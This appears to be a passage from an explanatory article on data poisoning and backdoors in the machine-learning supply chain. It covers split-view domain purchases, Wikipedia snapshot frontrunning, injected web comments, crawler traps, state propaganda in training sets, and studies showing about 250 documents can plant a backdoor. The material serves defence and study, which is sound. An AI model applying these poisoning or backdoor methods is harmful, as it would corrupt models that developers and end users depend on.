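# Trusting outside data and outside computation in machine learning

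## What does a machine learning pipeline take on trust?

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing rules. The result is a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs match the examples. For instance, a firm that trains on photographs labelled "cat" and "dog" gets a model that can label new photographs.

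People who build machine learning models rarely own everything they need, so they take text from other people's websites, pay contractors for labels and rent processors by the hour. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, uses the term "machine learning supply chain" for all the work from collecting a dataset to deploying a model. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that different organisations often handle different stages of this work for models that generate text or images. Their work is the taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, the US standards institute, and much of the vocabulary below comes from it.

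The outsiders in this chain play three roles. A data source is where a record originates, such as a website, a sensor or an annotator. A data collector gathers, labels or packages records and hands them to the developer. A computation provider owns or runs the machines on which the developer trains or serves a model.

### One project and its outsiders

A hypothetical developer, a company of a dozen people, wants a language model to answer questions from veterinary clinics. It starts by running a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, and collects ten million pages from journals, breeders' sites and pet owners' forums. The developer has only what each server sent that day. It cannot see who wrote a page or why, or whether the server sends the same page to everyone.

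Each of those pages will affect the model a little. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write training as a search for the weights Θ that make a sum as small as possible:

Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, zᵢ is the correct output for it, F_Θ is the model, and L measures how far the model's output is from zᵢ. For a language model, xᵢ is a stretch of text and zᵢ is the word that comes next. Every record adds a term to the sum, so everyone who supplies a record, including strangers, has some influence on the result.

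No one can read all of a large model's training text before training begins. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights needs about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading that much would take about 60,000 years without a break. How much this matters depends on what the model is supposed to learn from the text. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) sensibly argues that data from unknown authors may be an acceptable risk for teaching a model ordinary language, but unsuitable for specialised terms or critical tasks. For example, an anonymous forum post is a fair guide to how people describe a limping dog but a bad guide to the dose of a painkiller.

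To cover doses, the developer pays a contractor for 20,000 questions with answers by qualified vets. It will use them for fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task. Here, the task is to turn a general language model into a veterinary one. The developer also buys preference data, which records which of several answers a person judged better. For example, a vet might rank an answer that starts with a question about the cat's weight above one based on a guess. The developer receives files and an invoice, and cannot see whether the answers were written by a vet, a student, or a chatbot whose output a student pasted in.

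The developer owns no suitable processors, so it rents them from a computation provider. It sends code and data and gets back a file of weights and a log. Because it did not watch the machines, it does not know whether the provider ran the code as sent, used all the data or completed every step the developer paid for. A dishonest provider could also plant behaviour of its own in the finished model. Repeating the job to compare results is difficult because training involves randomness, so two runs can end with different weights even if both were done honestly.

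The developer loads a pretrained model from a public repository onto those machines, since training a language model from scratch would cost far more than it has. The download contains weights, some configuration files and a description of how the model was made. A programmer can read open-source software line by line and often find what is wrong with it, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may not be able to audit weights in the same way. They also report attacks in which hidden behaviour in a pretrained model survived the user's own fine-tuning. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records an industry meeting in September 2024 at which one participant described it as an open problem to verify that a model in a repository comes from its claimed authors and has not been altered.

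Finally, the developer tests its model on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. It trusts whoever wrote the key to have the right answers, and everyone upstream not to have trained on the questions. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in training data, makes the benchmark a test of memory. The developer can search its own crawl for the questions, but it cannot search the training data of the model it downloaded unless that model's makers published the data. Few developers of large models publish even the key details of their sources.

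eCampusOntario's *Attack Scenarios*, a page from an open textbook, treats training from scratch on outside data, fine-tuning a model from an untrusted source, and handing the training to a third party as separate situations, with the user in control of different things in each. The invented developer has parts of all of them at once. It chose the code and the settings, and most of what those settings act on came from someone else.

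### What an attacker would want

Poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. The maker of a worthless joint supplement might fill pet forums with made-up stories of recovery, hoping that the developer's model will recommend the product.

Attackers can try to make a model perform badly in general or only on inputs they care about. Vassilev and colleagues call the first kind of attack availability poisoning because it makes the model unusable, and they note that standard accuracy measurements usually reveal it because the damage is so large. The second kind leaves the model working well on all other inputs. In targeted poisoning, the affected inputs are a few particular cases, such as every question about one drug. Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

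A backdoor is a related kind of selective harm: behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. A veterinary model with a backdoor might give correct doses unless a question contains a certain odd phrase, and then give ten times the correct dose. Gu and colleagues built a working example with traffic signs. Their model mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a marker such as a yellow Post-it note was on the sign, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point.

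All of this concerns integrity, which in security engineering means that nobody has altered the data or computation, whereas confidentiality means that nobody has seen it who should not have. A public web page has no secrets to lose, but its integrity matters a good deal to a developer who trains on it. A computation provider's employee who copies the clinics' case records breaches confidentiality without altering them. Protecting one does little to protect the other. For example, federated learning lets several organisations train a shared model without handing over their raw data, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that it does not ensure the integrity of what the participants contribute.

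In NIST's terminology, Vassilev and colleagues use "integrity violation" only for attacks that make a model produce what the attacker wants, and classify a general loss of performance under availability. Both can start from the same kind of tampering with a file. They also mostly use "privacy" where traditional security taxonomies use "confidentiality".

### Error, thrift and malice

Most bad data is accidental. A tired vet types 50 mg for 5.0 mg, or the crawler garbles every page in a certain alphabet. Some suppliers cut corners to save money. The contractor might have a chatbot write the answers and bill for vets, or the computation provider might stop a training run early and charge for all of it. The harm can also be deliberate, when the supplier, or someone who has gained access to the supplier's files, wants the model to come out wrong.

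An ordinary quality check deals with the first two fairly well. Suppose the developer's own vet rereads n answers at random out of the 20,000, and a share q of them is bad. The chance of drawing at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 2% of the answers contain honest mistakes and the vet rereads 300, she has a 99.8% chance of drawing at least one mistaken answer. Cheating to save money is usually even more likely to be in her sample, because the contractor saves more by cheating on more records. If the contractor had a chatbot write one answer in ten, the vet will almost certainly draw several of those answers, though she must still recognise them.

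If someone has planted 20 hostile answers in the set, the chance of drawing even one falls to about 26%. Researchers at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor in their experiments. If the crawl of ten million pages contained 250 such documents, a reader who sampled 300 pages would have less than a 1% chance of drawing any of them. Even if she did, she might not notice, since a careful attacker writes records that look normal.

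Testing the finished model runs into the same trouble from another side. Gu and colleagues assume a cautious customer who accepts a model only if its accuracy on held-out data, examples kept back from training, reaches a set target. If a share p of those examples contains the trigger, then

measured accuracy = (1 − p) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + p × accuracy on triggered inputs

The customer does not know the backdoor's trigger, so test inputs almost never contain it, and the test result reflects only how the model performs on ordinary inputs. A test set a thousand times larger would measure that performance more precisely but would still give no information about how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Testing can detect mistakes and skimped training because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

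Errors, corner-cutting and attacks differ in how much effort goes into passing the check. Nobody works to get an error past it. A supplier who cuts corners will spend money to hide it, but no more than they saved, so a check should be enough if fooling it costs more than passing it honestly. An attacker expects to work at passing the check because the attack depends on it.

The distinction between a contractor who cuts costs and one who means harm depends on motive, but the developer sees only files. A contractor who means no harm can also copy answers from the web to save on wages and deliver text that someone else poisoned. So even if a developer is sure its contractor only wanted to save money, the data may still be malicious.

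### Grounds for trust

A developer that cannot do everything itself has, broadly, three sorts of reason to accept what outsiders give it.

A team building a pipeline can vet its suppliers by checking who they are, how past deliveries turned out, and what they stand to lose if they cheat. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) discusses this approach under the heading "Know Your Supplier". It suits contractors, who can be identified and want repeat business, but not ten million web pages by strangers. Even an honest supplier is a danger if its server has been hacked.

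It can inspect what it received by reading samples, looking for unusual records or testing the model's behaviour. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), written jointly with agencies from several other countries, now covers quarantining and testing data before use, and testing whether models perform as expected. Inspection doesn't require a judgement about the supplier. It is limited by the arithmetic above, and may have a deeper weakness too. Vassilev and colleagues mention research on backdoors designed to be undetectable, but leave open whether anyone could make them practical.

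The people running a pipeline can also ask for proof of how data or a model was made, meaning evidence they can check without taking the supplier's word. Provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people did to it, is one form of this evidence, and a few tools from cryptography can provide others.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in one of a dataset's 20,000 answers gives a completely different result. The dataset's publisher can post the hashes, and anyone who downloads the data can recompute them and compare. A mismatch shows that a file changed, but not whether someone corrected a typo or tampered with the data. A match means little if the person who swapped the file could also swap the posted hash.

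A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the contractor signs its file of answers, the developer can tell that the file came from the holder of the contractor's secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

A commitment is a published fingerprint that binds its author to a value before the value is revealed or checked. For example, a benchmark's organiser could publish the hash of the answer key in March and the key itself in June. Anyone could then check that the organiser had not changed the key after seeing the entries. If the key is short, the organiser should hash it together with a long random string, because otherwise a competitor could hash every possible key until one matched.

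These tools protect only what they cover, and only when people use them. NVIDIA now signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking such signatures at download is still a manual step. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who alters only the files shipped with a model's weights, such as the templates that wrap a user's question. Existing integrity checks rarely cover these files. A valid signature on the contractor's 20,000 answers also doesn't show that the doses in them are right, so the developer still needs a vet to read some.

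## How does altered data get into a training set?

An attacker usually can't change the developer's files directly. They can put something on the open web and hope that a crawler finds it, but a crawl covers only part of the web, and developers discard most of what they collect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers on poisoning skip this problem by assuming that the attacker can already change the training data. They asked whether an outsider could get chosen content into a particular dataset, and found two reliable ways to do it.

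### Web addresses that change hands

Maintainers of many large image datasets publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each, instead of the images themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from those addresses. Maintainers do this because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive, and copyright or privacy rules may forbid distributing copies. LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million captioned images, and COYO-700M, which lists about 750 million, are both distributed this way.

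The list stays fixed, but the content at its addresses can change. The maintainer may have recorded a photograph of a spaniel in 2021, but a developer who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets whatever the server sends then. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address. The simplest way to control an address is to take over its domain name. People lease domain names for a limited time, and when a holder stops paying, anyone can take over the lease. The new holder can then serve any picture at the old address, while the caption stays as the maintainer recorded it.

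To find out what this would cost, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in 2022, noted which had lapsed and were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) cost about $60 a year at 2023 prices. Older datasets generally had more lapsed domains, but $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

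Buying lapsed domains lets an attacker alter a dataset only for people who download it afterward. To find out whether people were still downloading the datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each one, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the requests. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, and they applied a further test to exclude general web crawlers. Even with these restrictions, they recorded more than 800 downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned.

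They also looked for signs that someone had already done it. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found nothing suspicious in LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of the domains where images had changed.

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic (SHA-256) hashes of their images, and the researchers gave the most popular download program an option to check them. COYO-700M has only a looser kind of fingerprint, which still matches after an image is resized and which an attacker can fool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper also came without cryptographic hashes.

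### Edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker can't buy Wikipedia's web address but can edit its articles. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit seems unlikely to be online when a developer collects the text.

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site, so developers normally use the snapshots it offers of the whole encyclopedia, which for English start on the 1st and 20th of each month. If an article contains a false sentence when the snapshot reaches it, the sentence stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor deletes it from the live page five minutes later. Making an edit just before the snapshot is called frontrunning.

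The English snapshot takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a regular order at much the same speed each time. Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach most articles to within about half an hour. They made no edits themselves. They took 18 months of edit history and measured how long it had taken editors to revert bad edits, and about a third of the reversions had taken more than an hour. The share of malicious edits that would get into the snapshot is then the average, over all articles, of

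(chance that nobody reverts the edit before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit comes before the snapshot, 0 if it comes after)

An attacker must edit late enough that editors don't have time to revert the change before the snapshot, but early enough for the snapshot to include it. With the best timing, the average was 6.5%.

The estimate doesn't mean that someone could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia in practice. The researchers acknowledge that an account that altered hundreds of thousands of articles in a day would run into Wikipedia's editing limits and bans. The estimate is more worrying when an attacker has a narrow aim. Someone who wants to alter only a few dozen articles on animal medicines would make few edits, and could try again at the next snapshot.

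Wikipedias in smaller languages are often easier to poison. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 Wikipedias in languages other than English and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The median share that an attacker could poison was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. A small encyclopedia takes less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when the snapshot will reach an article. Developers of models for these languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

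Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could take its snapshots of articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so they would usually revert a malicious edit before its article was saved, and roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. On English Wikipedia, editors would catch 50% of vandalism with a five-minute wait and 90% with a one-day wait. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would stop a plausible falsehood that no editor notices.

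### Comments on other people's pages

Split-view poisoning requires a published list of addresses, and frontrunning requires a timetable. An attacker who has neither could post text on websites that let strangers write. HalfLife, an analysis published in July 2026, estimates how much text from public comment sections would end up in a training set. The researchers simulated the injected comments instead of posting them on real websites, then put them through the steps that a developer's own data would go through.

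Those steps are known as curation: the filtering, cleaning and deduplication between raw collected data and the final training set. About 3.4% of crawled pages accept comments from the public. Of the simulated comments, 71.9% survived text extraction, in which software tries to keep a page's main text and drop its menus and other clutter. Of those, 5.5% survived the filters. Multiplying the three gives

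0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

If an attacker commented on every page that allows comments, about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an injected comment into the training set.

The chance that a single comment gets through, 0.719 × 0.055 or about 4%, is more useful for judging the risk. To get 250 documents into the set, enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments mentioned earlier, an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments on pages that the developer later crawls. If the veterinary company's ten million pages were typical, about 340,000 of them would accept comments, and the attacker would need to comment on fewer than 2% of those. Posting that many comments by hand would be tedious, but a program could do it easily.

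This is a rough guide for three reasons. The researchers detected comment sections from the pages' code, and they couldn't tell from that code whether a site blocks automated posts. They tested only one set of filters, the openly published Dolma 3, and companies with private filters may remove more or less. The comparison with 250 documents is loose because a comment is a few lines at the bottom of someone else's page, whereas the backdoor experiments used documents made for the purpose. Still, the researchers found that such comments could shift the preferences of small models.

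Some developers now have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. When HalfLife tested this on poisoned pages, a backdoor's trigger survived in only 6.7% of them, but an ordinary claim that one product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore seems to offer more protection against backdoors than against plain falsehoods, such as fake recommendations for joint supplements.

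Advertisements proved nearly useless for getting altered text into a training set, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites whose owners never see the text in advance. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of training data. About 93% were empty, because the archive stores a page as the server sends it, and advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. None of the slots held a text advertisement.

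They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the advertising slots would fill. Three quarters of the advertisements appeared inside a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read, so software that collects the page's text misses them. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was either Google's suggested topics or stray program code. The result covers advertisements that automated exchanges place, but not sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as part of the page.

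### What has turned up in real crawls

Some people who object to AI companies taking their work now serve the companies' crawlers junk data. A crawler trap, or tarpit, serves a crawler endless generated pages that link to one another, to slow it down. A poisoning service supplies text and code that look normal but contain deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected addresses of such tools that people had disclosed on Reddit, then searched Common Crawl for what the tools had served.

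The researchers found 564 different documents in the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. A trap called Nepenthes accounted for 495 of them and a blogger's home-made trap for 55. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a poisoning service whose developer encourages website owners to redirect crawlers to it. All the documents came from three sites run by the tools' developers. The researchers also checked one independent site that used Poison Fountain and found no trace of it in the archive, so there is little evidence yet that the service has spread through its volunteers.

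The total is also an undercount. It leaves out 4,353 documents from two sites belonging to the developer of another trap, Iocaine, because none of the Reddit posts had disclosed those sites. The researchers also could not see what AI companies' own crawlers had stored.

A document in the archive doesn't necessarily end up in a training set, so the researchers also searched FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. They went through more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls and found one of the 36 Nepenthes pages those crawls had captured. The page includes phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. A single page of nonsense is very unlikely to affect a model, but this one reached a training dataset from a hostile website without anyone having to break into a system.

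### Why filters miss false content

Curation pipelines exist to remove junk. A typical one extracts the text, identifies its language, applies rules about features such as punctuation and repeated words, and deletes near-copies. Some developers add a quality classifier, a small model that learns from examples which pages are worth keeping. All of these steps measure the form of a document, so a filter that measures spelling and sentence length would give "give 5.0 mg" and "give 50 mg" the same score. A program can easily count words on billions of pages, but to check a painkiller dose it would need a reliable source on veterinary drugs and a way to match each claim to it.

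Zhang and colleagues used Poison Fountain to test this. They collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, and three people checked a sample by hand. Of the code samples, 66.5% had at least one defect, such as a misused function or broken logic. One otherwise valid sample had its "if" and "else" branches swapped, so the program wrote an empty value exactly when it had data to write.

The researchers then ran Poison Fountain's code through the public filters for StarCoder2, an open model that writes programs. It passed 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for real code that nobody had filtered. A simple formula shows how little the filters helped:

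share defective after filtering = share defective before × (pass rate of defective samples ÷ pass rate of all samples)

If defective and sound code pass the filter equally often, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the share doesn't change. Here the share fell from 66.5% to 65.2%, so the fraction is about 0.98.

StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not web pages, so the result matters only if someone uploads the poisoned code to such a repository. A tool that automates this already exists. The researchers didn't train any models on the material, so the harm it would do is unknown.

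Filters removed more of Poison Fountain's prose. The filters for C4, an older web dataset, let through 50.8% of it, FineWeb's let through 13.0%, and those for a third dataset, DCLM-baseline, let through only 0.1%. The filters did not detect the errors. Most of the text resembles technical manuals, and one rule about the make-up of words removed most of it. The same rule removed genuine manuals even more often, so FineWeb's filters kept just 0.3% of a sample of real technical documentation. A classifier meant to rate educational value gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages.

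The same pattern appears beyond this one service. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the data from three published poisoning attacks that are known to change models, and the poisoned versions passed at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. This also affects how to interpret the 5.5% in the HalfLife estimate. Filters remove some of an attacker's comments along with some of everyone else's text, and the attacker can make up for the loss by posting more.

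### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Governments can publish far more than a blogger with a crawler trap, and several groups have warned that Russia is trying to influence chatbots by flooding the web. The evidence is hard to interpret because a chatbot can repeat a false claim for two reasons. The first is that many chatbots search the web when a question arrives and add what they find to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the claim may disappear from the answers as soon as the search engine drops the page. The second is that the model learned the claim in training. Only this counts as poisoning, and removing the page doesn't remove the claim from the model.

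Most of the warnings concern the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, cites a French government investigation that found more than 190 such sites, and a later count of over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some of the sites have very few readers, which is one reason to suspect they are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). But in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda.

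In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) objects that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

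In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots several times from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions about details that no mainstream outlet had covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", topics on which little reliable information exists, and find little evidence of grooming.

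The low figures are a useful correction to the 33%, although 13 questions in English on a single day can't establish how often such answers occur. The explanation is less convincing, because finding the citations in data voids doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone can exploit a void by publishing thousands of articles on a subject that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues allow that people may create some voids artificially, and Lawfare argues that accidental exposure and deliberate seeding both contribute. The test is also weak evidence about training, since all four chatbots could search the web.

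The best evidence of altered data in training sets concerns China. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached almost 24%. When given the first half of distinctive phrases from this material, commercial models also completed them 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests they were trained on it.

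To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers took copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese, and trained each further on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random Chinese web text. All three made answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that further training on concentrated text only imperfectly reproduces the effect of mixing in a small share from the start. They also believe that the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. The articles were written to persuade people, and crawlers happened to collect them.

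None of these studies shows that the Pravda network has changed the weights of a commercial model. The Chinese case makes it plausible that a state could do so with enough text, but the effect may be hard to predict from a model's origins. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares four models built on the same base and further trained for different language communities. When asked in Russian about contested claims on the war in Ukraine, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

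TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda network's domains from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions. This is easy and sensible, but propaganda spreads beyond the sites that publish it first. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news domain. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in search results. Trained readers labeled 2,183 results in nine languages, and a blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the documents that supported a Russian narrative, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the text itself did better, but the best of them scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means catching every such document with no false alarms. The smaller models often flagged pages that merely discussed a narrative, so a developer who used them to clean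 a crawl would risk deleting articles that debunk the propaganda.

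## How much altered data does it take to change a model?

Researchers used to describe an attacker's power mainly as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then put them through post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training.

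If an attacker must alter a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. If a poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, the average in the experiments described next, then 0.1% of the data is about 7,000 documents for a model with 600 million weights and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion. For the 11 trillion tokens in the estimate cited earlier, 0.1% would be more than six million documents. An attacker who can get 7,000 pages into a crawl may be unable to get in six million.

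The 2024 experiments couldn't show whether the effect of poison depended on its share of the training data or on its total amount. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens of poison.

### The same 250 documents at every size

The earlier figure of 250 documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger models more text, as a developer would. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset.

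They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to see whether the amount of clean data mattered when the model size stayed the same. This made eight combinations of model size and dataset, and the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination three times with each of three amounts of poison, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a model has learned to follow instructions.

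To detect gibberish they used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish scores much higher than normal prose. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

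The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model. Halfway through, every model had been trained on about 125 poisoned documents, but the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

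Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution. Another plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean documents contain almost nothing that contradicts the poison.

These results suggest that if the veterinary company expanded its crawl from ten million pages to a hundred million, an attacker would need about the same number of poisoned pages as before and would have ten times as many places to put them. Under the older assumption, the attacker would need ten times as many poisoned pages. The results may not hold for the largest commercial models. Nobody has published a test on 11 trillion tokens, which is about forty times the size of the biggest dataset in the experiment.

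### Why 250 is not a safety limit

Souly and colleagues tested a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they continued training from published, partly trained copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

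How the poisoned examples were spread across batches mattered somewhat. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, which here meant 1,024 examples. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. The researchers guess that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments that involve poison, so packing many poisoned examples into one adjustment uses more of them than necessary. They expect a real attacker's documents to be thinly spread anyway.

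In one test, the researchers trained on batches made entirely of poisoned examples, starting from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and almost at the end. The backdoor worked well after four batches in every case, so the amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no difference. But four batches is about 4,100 examples, far more than 250.

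The researchers then tested fine-tuning, which uses much smaller datasets. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the German backdoor on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch languages on more than 80% of triggered questions, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

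They fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results:

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the total number of examples and b is the number of poisoned ones. For a fixed success rate, b grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the b needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is unreliable for datasets much larger than those they tested.

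The settings of the training run had a bigger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. (The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights.)

*SilentCall* (2026) found a much higher threshold for a different backdoor, which makes an agent (a model that acts by using software tools) call a tool that the user didn't ask for. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those were 49% of the data. It became common from about 1,000. Near the threshold, the outcome varied randomly from run to run. Clean examples did little to stop the attack but helped to hide it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also tended to misbehave without the trigger, which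 would make the backdoor easier to notice.

Complicated triggers also need more data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers that work only when several separate strings all appear in the input. After 10,000 examples, some runs hadn't learned the trigger when it required nine strings, and most runs hadn't learned it when it required ten.

These results support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, at least for backdoors, but they don't establish one threshold for every attack. Even a developer who knew that its dataset held only 200 poisoned documents couldn't conclude that the model was safe, since the attacker might have chosen a behaviour that is easier to teach than gibberish.

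### Damage that does depend on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same size, trained for the same time. They measured the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and found that

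Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. The damage depends on the share of poison, so adding clean data reduces it. The exponent a determines how fast.

A simple argument gives a = 2. A small share ε of poisoned data moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss on clean text is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance. Reducing the poisoned share to a tenth would therefore reduce the damage to a hundredth.

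The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that an ordinary smooth bowl can't produce exponents like these. They show that such exponents can arise when much of the useful information is in rare, extreme examples, but they offer this only as a hypothesis about real language models.

For general damage, the percentage of altered data is still the sensible measure, and a bigger dataset protects the developer. It protects much less against backdoors.

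### What later training removes

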